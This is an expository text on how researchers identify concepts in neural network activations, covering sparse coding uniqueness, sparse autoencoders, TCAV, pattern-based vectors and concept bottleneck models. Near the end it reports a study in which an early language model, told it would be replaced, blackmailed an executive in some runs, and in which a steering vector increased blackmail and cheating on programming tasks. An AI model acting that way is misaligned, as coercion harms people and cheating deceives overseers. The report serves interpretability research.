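If we prefer the code with the fewest active concepts, we get concept 2. We also get concept 2 if we prefer the smallest total strength, since 0.618 is less than 2. Both rules give this answer even if the input contained concepts 1 and 3. Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, so we can't detect this mistake by measuring reconstruction error.

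The preference for concept 2 makes sense if strengths vary continuously. Concept 2 alone always produces an activation along arrow 2, whereas concepts 1 and 3 together do so only when their strengths are exactly equal, which would almost never happen. But if concepts are either off or on at strength 1, concept 2 alone produces $\mathbf{d}_2$ and never $0.618\,\mathbf{d}_2$, and the only combination that fits is concepts 1 and 3 both on. The two assumptions therefore give contradictory answers for the same activation.

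Most points in the plane do not lie on an arrow. Suppose the true code has concept 1 at strength 1 and concept 3 at 0.5. Without negative strengths, three pairs of concepts reproduce the activation exactly:

| Active concepts | Strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (the truth) | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.309 | 0.809 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.118 and 0.809 | 1.927 |

Counting active concepts gives a three-way tie. The smallest total breaks the tie in favour of concepts 1 and 2, which is wrong.

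### When the sparsest code is unique

Such ties cannot occur when the codes have few enough active concepts. The limit depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) credits the spark to Donoho and Elad. If two different codes with at most $k$ active concepts each produce the same activation, their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ maps it to zero, so some set of at most $2k$ columns is linearly dependent. That is impossible if the spark is greater than $2k$. A code with fewer active concepts than half the spark is therefore the unique sparsest code for its activation.

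Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that when the spark reaches this maximum, every code with fewer than $(d+1)/2$ non-zero entries is the unique sparsest code for its input. The pentagon reaches the two-dimensional maximum of 3 because no two of its arrows lie on the same line. Its limit is therefore 1.5, so only inputs with one active concept are guaranteed a unique sparsest code. No dictionary with more than two directions can have a higher limit in two dimensions.

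When two arrows point in opposite directions, one is −1 times the other, so the spark is 2 and the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness even for a single active concept. Forbidding negative strengths, as sparse autoencoders usually do, solves this case, but the spark doesn't take signs into account.

In 1,000 dimensions the spark can be as high as 1,001, which would make codes with up to 500 active concepts unique. This number is of limited practical use. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general, and the uniqueness argument assumes activations without any noise. Researchers therefore often use the mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign:

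$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|} .$$

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the bound $\text{spark} \geq 1 + 1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two arrows. In the pentagon, $\mu$ is 0.809, the overlap between arrows 144 degrees apart. The bound is then 2.24, and since the spark is a whole number, it must be at least 3.

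The bound is much looser for larger layers. In the earlier example of 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, overlaps could reach 0.2. The bound then gives a spark of at least 6, which guarantees unique codes only when at most two concepts are active. Spacing the directions better improves the guarantee, but a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions cannot have coherence much below $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 1,000 dimensions, coherence therefore cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than about 16 active concepts.

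Like the stricter capacity limits, these guarantees cover the worst combination of concepts. A search for the code with the smallest total can usually recover many more concepts than the guarantees promise, but it still requires the correct dictionary.

### From a unique code to a unique dictionary

Researchers have to infer a trained network's dictionary from its activations. If only one concept is active at a time, the pentagon's activations lie on five spokes, and the five directions are visible in a plot. If two concepts may be active at once, the activations fill the plane. Any two directions that don't lie on the same line can then reproduce every point, if we allow negative strengths, so a limit of two active concepts doesn't rule out any such pair.

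More dimensions make it possible to recover the directions when several concepts are active at once. Squires and Ravikumar prove a version of a 2006 theorem with three conditions:

- No input has more than $k$ active concepts.
- The spark of the dictionary is greater than $2k$.
- Every combination of up to $k$ concepts occurs in the data.

The data then determine the dictionary up to reordering and rescaling. For $k = 2$, the idea of the proof is to look at the planes spanned by pairs of concepts. Inputs in which only concepts 1 and 2 are active lie in one plane, and inputs in which only concepts 1 and 3 are active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of concept 1. Any other dictionary with at most two active concepts per input must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines.

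The third condition is hard to meet with real text or images. If "red" and "triangle" always occur together, the argument can't separate them. The theorem also compares only dictionaries with the same number of directions, so it does not determine how many concepts there are.

Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the second condition after training a sparse autoencoder, using a lower bound on the spark such as the one from coherence. This check is hard to pass. An autoencoder that uses 32 latents per input needs a spark above 64, but in 1,000 dimensions the coherence bound for a large dictionary cannot get much above 33. Failing the check does not show that the dictionary is ambiguous, because the true spark may be much higher than the bound.

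### Concepts as hidden variables

Squires and Ravikumar place these results in a common framework, in which concepts are hidden random variables that generate the activations. A model in this framework consists of a probability distribution over the concepts and a rule, which may involve chance, that turns concepts into activations. Together, these two parts predict how often each activation occurs. By Bayes' rule, they also define a concept extractor, which gives the probability of each concept once we have seen an activation.

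Two models can predict the same activations and still extract different concepts. In the paper's smallest example, the layer has two possible states, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time.

- *Model 1* has two concepts, $a$ with probability $3/4$ and $b$ with probability $1/4$. Concept $b$ always produces $v$. Concept $a$ produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ one third of the time. State $u$ therefore occurs with probability $3/4 \times 2/3 = 1/2$.
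- *Model 2* has two equally likely concepts, $c$ and $d$. Concept $c$ always produces $u$, and concept $d$ always produces $v$.

Suppose we observe $v$. Under model 2, the concept was certainly $d$. Under model 1, it was $a$ or $b$ with equal probability, because each produces $v$ in a quarter of all inputs. The models therefore differ in more than the names of their concepts. In model 1, some of the randomness comes from noise between the concept and the activation, whereas in model 2 all of it comes from variation in the concepts. We can't tell which model is right by counting how often $u$ and $v$ occur.

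A researcher therefore has to limit which models to consider. The paper's main result, the intersection theorem, shows how to check whether the limits are strict enough. It applies if all the allowed concept distributions cover the same range of values, and if the rule is a continuous one-to-one function, possibly followed by a fixed type of noise. For any two models that predict the same activations, a function then translates one model's concepts into the other's.

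After translation, the concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about concepts, and the rule that accepts them must still satisfy the assumptions about rules. The theorem reduces identifiability to finding the translations that meet each condition, then keeping those that meet both. If only reorderings and rescalings remain, the data identify the concepts.

For the rotated concepts, if we assume only a linear rule, any invertible matrix can translate one set of concepts into another. If the concepts must also be independent with variance 1, only rotations and reflections remain. If we also exclude Gaussian concepts, only reorderings and sign changes remain. In the sparse case, a translation must turn every code with at most $k$ active concepts into another such code, and only reorderings and rescalings do this.

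Interventions can also exclude rival models. In the earlier example of a round cloud of two Gaussian concepts, suppose an experimenter can quadruple the variance of concept 1 without affecting concept 2. The cloud then stretches along $\mathbf{d}_1$, revealing a direction that could not be identified from the original data. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same change would make two independent values correlated, so it could not be a change to one concept alone. Squires and Ravikumar expect such information to make more general models identifiable, but they leave extending their theorem to future work. The experimenter would also need to change a single concept, which is difficult when we are still trying to find out what the concepts are.

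| Setting | Assumption | What becomes unique | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dictionary | Fewer active concepts than half the spark | The code | Nobody knows the dictionary |
| No more concepts than dimensions, linear rule | Independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian | The directions and the code | Excludes superposition and related concepts |
| More concepts than dimensions, linear rule | At most $k$ active, spark above $2k$, all combinations occur | The dictionary and the code | Related concepts rarely occur in all combinations |
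| Gaussian concepts at right angles, linear rule | An intervention changes the variance of one concept only | The direction of that concept, and in two dimensions both directions | The experimenter must isolate one concept |

### What sparse autoencoders recover

Even when a uniqueness theorem guarantees that there is only one right answer, a particular method may fail to find it. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of theorem to get from activations to concepts. The first shows that networks trained to classify recover the hidden factors behind their data up to a linear map. The second shows when sparse coding can undo that map. However, as they acknowledge in their 2025 preprint, the first theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors, and a layer in superposition has fewer. The two theorems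 together therefore do not prove that concepts can be recovered from such a layer.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder that has no bias and uses the same weights to read and to reconstruct. If the true concepts are so sparse that hardly any input has more than one, the best autoencoder recovers them, and the solution is unique. This is not guaranteed when several concepts are active at once.

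In one example, three concepts are represented in two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. With true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activations are (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third concepts mostly cancel out. The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activations exactly, but the first concept appears strongest when it is actually the weakest, and the third is missed completely.

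The autoencoder causes only part of this loss, because the layer itself has kept only the difference between the second and third concepts. Another of their examples separates the layer's loss from the autoencoder's. Three concepts are represented by arrows 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so the layer cannot register the 0.3 that all three have in common. A perfect reader could still return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it also loses the second concept, which the activations still contain.

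Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations perfectly without recovering a single true feature. For example, suppose the true directions are the two axes of a plane, and an autoencoder has four latents that point along the diagonals. Each latent measures the activation along its own direction, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. For every point in the plane, the active latents add up to exactly that point, although none of them lies along an axis, so perfect reconstruction alone is no evidence for the recovered concepts. A penalty on the total strength of the latents would favour the true directions here, because representing a concept of strength 1 takes a total of 1 on its own axis and 1.41 on the diagonals.

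Their experiments are more encouraging than this theorem. They created artificial activations from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each inactive on 99% of inputs, and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an overlap of more than 0.95 with it. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents active recovered 84.9% of the features. One with a plain ReLU recovered none, and its best matches had an average overlap of 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. The data satisfied the assumption of sparse linear features in both cases, so the difference in recovery came from the method.

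An autoencoder with a correct dictionary can still produce the wrong code, because it computes the code with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, whereas finding the sparsest code generally requires a separate search for each input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared the two approaches on artificial data. Once there were enough dimensions for the theory to guarantee recovery, the searches recovered the true codes almost perfectly, while the autoencoders stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 on a correlation score with a maximum of 1. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a search but keeping its dictionary did not close the gap. A search that learned its own dictionary did well, so the autoencoder had also learned a poor dictionary.

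Demanding too much sparsity can also distort the concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on correlated features at right angles to each other, the easiest geometry to separate. When an autoencoder was allowed too few active latents per input, it mixed the correlated features in a way that depended on the sign of the correlation. Researchers set the number of active latents directly or influence it through a penalty, but with a real network they have no list of true features to check their choice against. Squires and Ravikumar note that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also return very different concepts.

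### From "identifiable" to "a concept"

Squires and Ravikumar stress that identifiability is always relative to a class of models. If the data identify a dictionary among all those with at most $k$ active concepts per input, no other dictionary in that class fits, but the network may represent its concepts in a way that falls outside the class. Squires and Ravikumar list this case, in which none of the permitted models is correct, as an unsolved problem. Getting a reconstruction from an autoencoder does not rule it out, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder can still return one when the features violate its assumptions.

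The sixteen coloured shapes show how a wrong assumption can produce a unique answer. Suppose a brighter picture activates its colour neuron and its shape neuron more strongly. The activations then lie on sixteen lines, one for each combination. A researcher who assumes one active concept per picture gets a dictionary of sixteen directions, such as "red triangle" and "blue square". This dictionary meets the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. Its spark only has to be greater than 2, and it is 4 because "red triangle" plus "blue square" equals "red square" plus "blue triangle". "Red triangle" is therefore identifiable, although the layer has separate neurons for red and triangle and none for their combination.

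The researcher could instead assume that each picture has two active concepts, one colour and one shape. Most people would consider this list more natural, but the activations do not identify its directions. Every picture contains exactly one colour and one shape, at equal strength, so we can add any vector to all four colour directions and subtract it from all four shape directions without changing a single activation. The data determine only differences, such as the one between red and blue. Here we could find the directions by looking at individual neurons, but in superposition concepts usually don't have their own neurons.

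The equation $z = Dc$ describes only one layer, so it doesn't determine whether the network uses a concept. Two networks could produce identical activations in that layer, while the next layer reads the direction for "red" in the first network and ignores it in the second. Any dictionary identifiable from the first network's activations would also be identifiable from the second's. On Freiesleben's account, "red" would be a represented concept only in the first network, since removing it from the second would not change any prediction.

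A uniqueness theorem can also hold when people can't understand the result. Klindt and colleagues try to fill this gap with human judgement. They assume that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, so a dictionary that scores higher on tests with people should be closer to the truth. This assumption is plausible for "elephant" as opposed to "elephant or ball", but it excludes by definition any true feature that people find hard to understand. The tests also depend on context. In Klindt and colleagues' example, a person asked to pick the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android" may choose "android" when thinking of fruit and "orange" when thinking of operating systems.

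## Concepts defined by labelled examples

Activations alone are often consistent with several lists of concepts, but a person can supply the list. If we collect photographs of striped things and photographs of other things, we can define "striped" as whatever the first set shares and the second lacks, and then look for something in the network that tracks the difference. We can do this without deciding what else the layer represents. However, Poeta and colleagues note that concepts people define in advance generally require data annotated for those concepts.

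### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for labelled concepts in the single neurons of image networks. They merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of these labels mark individual pixels. The networks were convolutional, which means that each neuron, or unit, applies the same weights at many positions in a picture and so produces a map of activations. The method scores every unit against every concept:

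1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the area $M$ where it exceeds that level.
3. Compare $M$ with the area $L$ that carries the concept's label, adding up the areas over all relevant pictures:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} .$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04.

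The meaning of a score of 0.04 depends on how much of the total area the concept covers. If the concept covers 10%, a unit that marks 0.5% of the total area can't score above 0.05, even if every marked pixel falls on the concept. If the concept covers only 0.5%, the same unit reaches 0.04 when just 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is safer for comparing networks than for naming a particular unit.

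They also asked people whether the labels fitted the units in AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because Broden's colours and textures suited only a minority of the units there.

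In their most informative experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. As with the word embeddings, the next step can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs need not change. The match between units and labels therefore depended on the original axes, and an arbitrary direction in the layer would usually have matched a label less well.

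A unit that responds to something without a label in Broden scores poorly, even if it responds to that thing cleanly. If a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, it receives only the highest-scoring label, so a polysemantic neuron can appear in the results with only one meaning.

### Turning examples into a direction

A concept that has no neuron of its own may still have a direction in activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to find this direction from examples. They feed the network photographs of striped things and a random set of photographs, record a layer's activations, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped examples.

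To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they take each zebra photograph and ask how the network's zebra score $h$ would change if its activations $a$ moved a tiny step along $v$. This rate of change is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v .$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of $S$, so a concept with a tiny effect on those 90 photographs gets the same score as one with a large effect.

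Any two groups of photographs produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one network, this test removed results that made "dotted" appear important for zebras.

The TCAV paper then tested its method on a case where the answer was roughly known. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. The word always matched the photograph in one training set and was sometimes random in the others. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without words. All four networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks relied on the image to different degrees,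 and the scores differed accordingly. Fifty people also used heat maps of important pixels to judge whether the image or the word mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A concept chosen by the user can also be useful to an expert. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using the signs doctors look for as concepts. For mild disease, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It also often graded mild cases as moderate, so the score suggested a possible cause of the error that a doctor could act on.

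But the t-test checks only whether the result is stable, and the examples of a concept can have other features in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the executives in the examples wore suits. Retraining the vector with new random photographs would not remove the suits from the CEO set, so this association could persist however many times the vector was retrained.

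### What the examples pick out

The 2017 experiments left open how much the results depended on the labelled pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed only the labelled pictures, applying the same methods to the same scene-classification network. They used two sets, ADE20k and Pascal, both parts of Broden.

Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when used with ADE20k and with Pascal. It labelled one neuron a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Polysemantic neurons could produce such a result, but most of these neurons did not count as detectors for both concepts, because the score for the other set's label was usually below 0.04.

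The concept activation vectors barely agreed either. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Yet the classifiers worked reasonably well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the different mix of pictures in each dataset caused the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data.

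Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes to examine the problem, which let them control how concepts occurred together. They trained a network on each of three versions of the data. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two vectors were somewhat similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

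This can make a TCAV score misleading. In the version where only triangles were red, "red" scored highly for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The high score came from the overlap between the vectors. The vector for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", since each shape has only one colour. It therefore also represented "not blue and not green".

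Position can enter a concept in the same way. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, the vector had large entries for the left of the picture and near-zero entries elsewhere. A researcher who calls this vector "striped" would overlook that it also encodes position. Nicolson and colleagues also used this property deliberately. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from a random vector's.

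A concept defined this way depends on the counterexamples as well as the examples. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. With random skin pictures as counterexamples, the classifiers for these signs were right only 50 to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60 to 75%. But this may also change the concept, because a classifier can separate irregular streaks from no streaks by detecting streaks of any kind. Simple distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, were easier to detect, at 80 to 90%.

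The choice of layer causes a further difficulty. Ideally, adding the "striped" vector in an early layer would have the same effect as adding a later layer's own "striped" vector in that later layer. The early addition would then have to change the later layer by the same amount on every input, which a ReLU prevents. If a neuron's input rises from −2 to −1, its output stays at zero, but if the input rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact agreement is possible only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats each time the early vector is added. They considered this unlikely in practice, and they found no consistent pair of vectors in their experiments.

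TCAV scores can therefore disagree between layers. For the class of solid red squares, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Complete disagreement, with the layers split evenly, was rare. It occurred for 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial data and 2.1% in a sample from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and plotting which parts of the picture each vector covers.

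### One vector for reading and another for writing

A classifier's vector for a concept depends on what else varies in the pictures, even when the concept's own direction stays the same. So two vectors for "rock" at right angles do not necessarily mean that the network has two concepts of rock.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents concept 1 along $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and concept 2 along $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If their strengths are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the activation is $a = c_1\mathbf{d}_1 + c_2\mathbf{d}_2$. Reading along $\mathbf{d}_1$ gives

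$$\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot a = c_1 + 0.6\,c_2 ,$$

so concept 2 at full strength looks like concept 1 at 0.6. To read concept 1 alone, we need a vector at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_2$, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". The vector $\mathbf{r} = (1, -0.75)$ has this property, because $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$, and it returns exactly $c_1$. It points about 37 degrees away from $\mathbf{d}_1$.

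For steering, by contrast, $\mathbf{d}_1$ is a better direction than $\mathbf{r}$. Adding $\mathbf{d}_1$ to the activation raises $c_1$ by 1 and leaves $c_2$ unchanged. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ also strongly suppresses concept 2, because $\mathbf{r}$ equals $1.56\,\mathbf{d}_1 - 0.94\,\mathbf{d}_2$.

| Vector | Reading it returns | Change when we add it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ | $c_1 + 0.6\,c_2$ | Concept 1 rises by 1, concept 2 stays the same |
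| $\mathbf{r} = (1, -0.75)$ | $c_1$ | Concept 1 rises by 1.56, concept 2 falls by 0.94 |

"The concept's vector" therefore refers to two vectors, one for detecting the concept and one for steering with it. They are the same if the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other. In superposition they generally differ, and once the other concepts' directions span the layer's activation space, no detection vector can be at right angles to all of them.

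Training on examples pushes a classifier towards something like $\mathbf{r}$, because ignoring concept 2 improves its accuracy. TCAV then uses the same vector as if it were $\mathbf{d}_1$, a direction in which the concept increases. In our two-dimensional layer, suppose the network's output for the class is $c_2$. Concept 1 has no effect on this output, so a step along $\mathbf{d}_1$ correctly leaves it unchanged, but a step along $\mathbf{r}$ lowers it on every input. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which we would read as strong evidence that concept 1 lowers the output for the class. Retraining with new random examples would not help, since the error is the same each time.

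Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, identified this problem and proposed a different vector for the direction itself. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. They instead predict the activations from the label, which for a concept that is either present or absent amounts to subtracting two averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}} .$$

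If concept 2 is equally common in both groups, its contributions cancel and only $\mathbf{d}_1$ remains. They call the result a pattern-based vector.

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based vectors with classifiers' vectors on networks where they could add or remove a concept in a picture and measure how the activations changed, which gave them the concept's true direction. In one case, they had stamped a date and time on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a training set. The pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, for each of three datasets, but the classifiers' vectors were better at telling whether the concept was present. They therefore recommend the classifier for detection and the pattern for tasks that require a direction.

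One such task is to make a network stop relying on an irrelevant cue. The VGG16 network was retrained with a penalty on its sensitivity to the vector for the stamp. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62% of the picture's relevance to the stamp. Retraining with the pattern-based vector reduced this to 26%, while the four kinds of classifier vector left it between 54 and 60%. Accuracy on pictures without the stamp fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

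Subtracting averages can still mix related concepts. Suppose concept 1 has strength 1 in every example and 0 in every counterexample, while concept 2 appears at strength 1 in half of the examples and a tenth of the counterexamples. The difference of the averages is then $\mathbf{d}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{d}_2$. If concept 1 is "dog" and concept 2 is "lawn", steering with this vector would add both. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

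### Building the concepts into the network

Researchers can also build labelled concepts into a network instead of searching for them in a trained one. A concept bottleneck model, named by Koh and colleagues in 2020, first predicts a score for each concept in a list, such as "hooked beak" and "green wings", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and see how each contributed to the answer.

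This guarantees that the network uses the numbers, but not that the numbers mean what their labels suggest. Suppose the model gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.91 for parrots and 0.97 for hawks. Both scores indicate a hooked beak, but the final step can use the difference between them to tell the birds apart. The scores then carry information about the class beyond the concepts, which researchers call leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes leakage as a problem for all such models and cites a 2023 result by Yan and colleagues, who replaced the concepts with random words and obtained similar accuracy.

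This is less surprising if the concept scores are an invertible linear function of the activations, with as many scores as activations. The final step can then undo that function, just as the rotation of AlexNet's units can be undone, and recover everything in the original layer. This works whether the scores are labelled with parts of birds or with random words, so high accuracy in this case is not evidence that the labels are correct.

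Researchers now limit leakage by restricting how many concepts may contribute to a decision, which leaves fewer stray signals for the final step to combine. They compare models at the same limit. Under this restriction, bottleneck models with concepts chosen in advance often perform much worse than ordinary networks. The chosen concepts may not predict the class well, or the pictures may not contain enough information to learn them. Some concepts generated by language models, such as "spicy" or "loud", are not visible at all.

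De Santis and colleagues therefore choose the concepts after looking at a trained network. They extract candidates with a sparse autoencoder, and a language model names each one from ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. They treat each name only as a hypothesis. The language model then labels up to 1,000 pictures for each concept, and they train a new bottleneck layer on these labels. With the same limit on the number of concepts, the resulting models were consistently more accurate than earlier bottleneck models. The candidates come from the network, but labelled examples still determine what each concept in the bottleneck is supposed to mean.

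### Information that the network ignores

Outside bottleneck models, a successful probe (a classifier that predicts a label from a layer's activations) shows only that the layer contains enough information to predict that label. Barez and colleagues recount that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in language models' activations, including parts of speech and sentence length. They warn that it is hard to know what one can conclude from the presence of this information.

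For example, a probe may easily detect sentence length in a layer because many other signals depend on it, even if the next layer never reads length itself. The probe would be just as accurate if the next layer did read it, as with the two networks that differed only in whether the next layer read "red".

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of an image network and found that all the objects used to explain "bathroom" in one experiment were harder to recognise than "bathroom" itself. An explanation of "bathroom" through "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises the room by first recognising these objects. But if it is better at recognising the room than the toilet, it probably identifies the room partly by other means. The researchers argue that a concept should be easy to learn before it is used in an explanation, but they don't consider this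 sufficient.

A failed probe is also ambiguous. The layer may lack the concept, the examples may be too few or too mixed, or the layer may represent the concept in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. Any of these could explain the low accuracy for the dermatologists' signs.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), researchers at Anthropic combined labelled examples with steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", had the model write short stories about a character experiencing each emotion, and labelled each story with the word they had used in the request. They fed the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This is close to the pattern-based method,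 with the other emotions as counterexamples.

The vectors also picked up things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which these varied most, and removed each emotion vector's components along those directions. In the example with two concepts, removing from $\mathbf{d}_1$ its component along $\mathbf{d}_2$ gives $(0.64, -0.48)$, which points in the same direction as the reading vector $\mathbf{r}$. The correction therefore makes a vector better for reading. But if a removed direction represents a concept that overlaps with the emotion, steering with the corrected vector will also push against that concept.

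One test checked whether the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. A user tells the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading increased and the "calm" reading fell. A probe that detected only words such as "scared" would have missed the difference.

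They also tested whether the vectors influence behaviour. In one scenario, the model is an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector to its activations made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. The "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve properly. The researchers do not conclude that the model feels anything.

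Changing the activations changed what the model did, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, though weaker evidence that the vector represents only desperation. Stories about desperate people also tend to involve urgency, high stakes and few options, and an average over them would include these features if they are less common in the stories about other emotions. Separating desperation from these features would require examples in which they vary independently, such as stories about calm characters under a deadline.

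The researchers labelled every vector with one of 171 words before the experiment began, so they could predict that a dangerous dose would raise the activation of the "afraid" vector and then check. The list also limited what they could find. If the model represents two kinds of fear that English covers with one word, averaging over the stories would combine them into a single vector. If it uses a state that people have no word for, no story would have been labelled with that state.

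## Concepts as the directions that a sparse code finds

One proposal uses sparse coding to find concepts without a list of labels. It defines a layer's concepts as the directions in a dictionary that reproduces the layer's activations with only a few directions active on each input. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which only one such dictionary exists, but researchers still have to find it, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

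*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to neuroscientists who showed in 1996 that sparse coding can explain what simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a layer of the small open language model Gemma-2-2B. The layer has 2,304 dimensions and each SAE has 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension. At each position in a text, an SAE works in three steps:

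1. The encoder multiplies the activations $z$ by a matrix and adds a bias, $Wz + b$, which gives every latent a score.
2. A sparsifying step sets most of the scores to zero. The result is the code $c$.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by the code, and adds a fixed vector: $\hat{z} = Dc + b'$.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i .$$

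The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the total strength of the code, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise the SAE could double the length of every direction and halve the code, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

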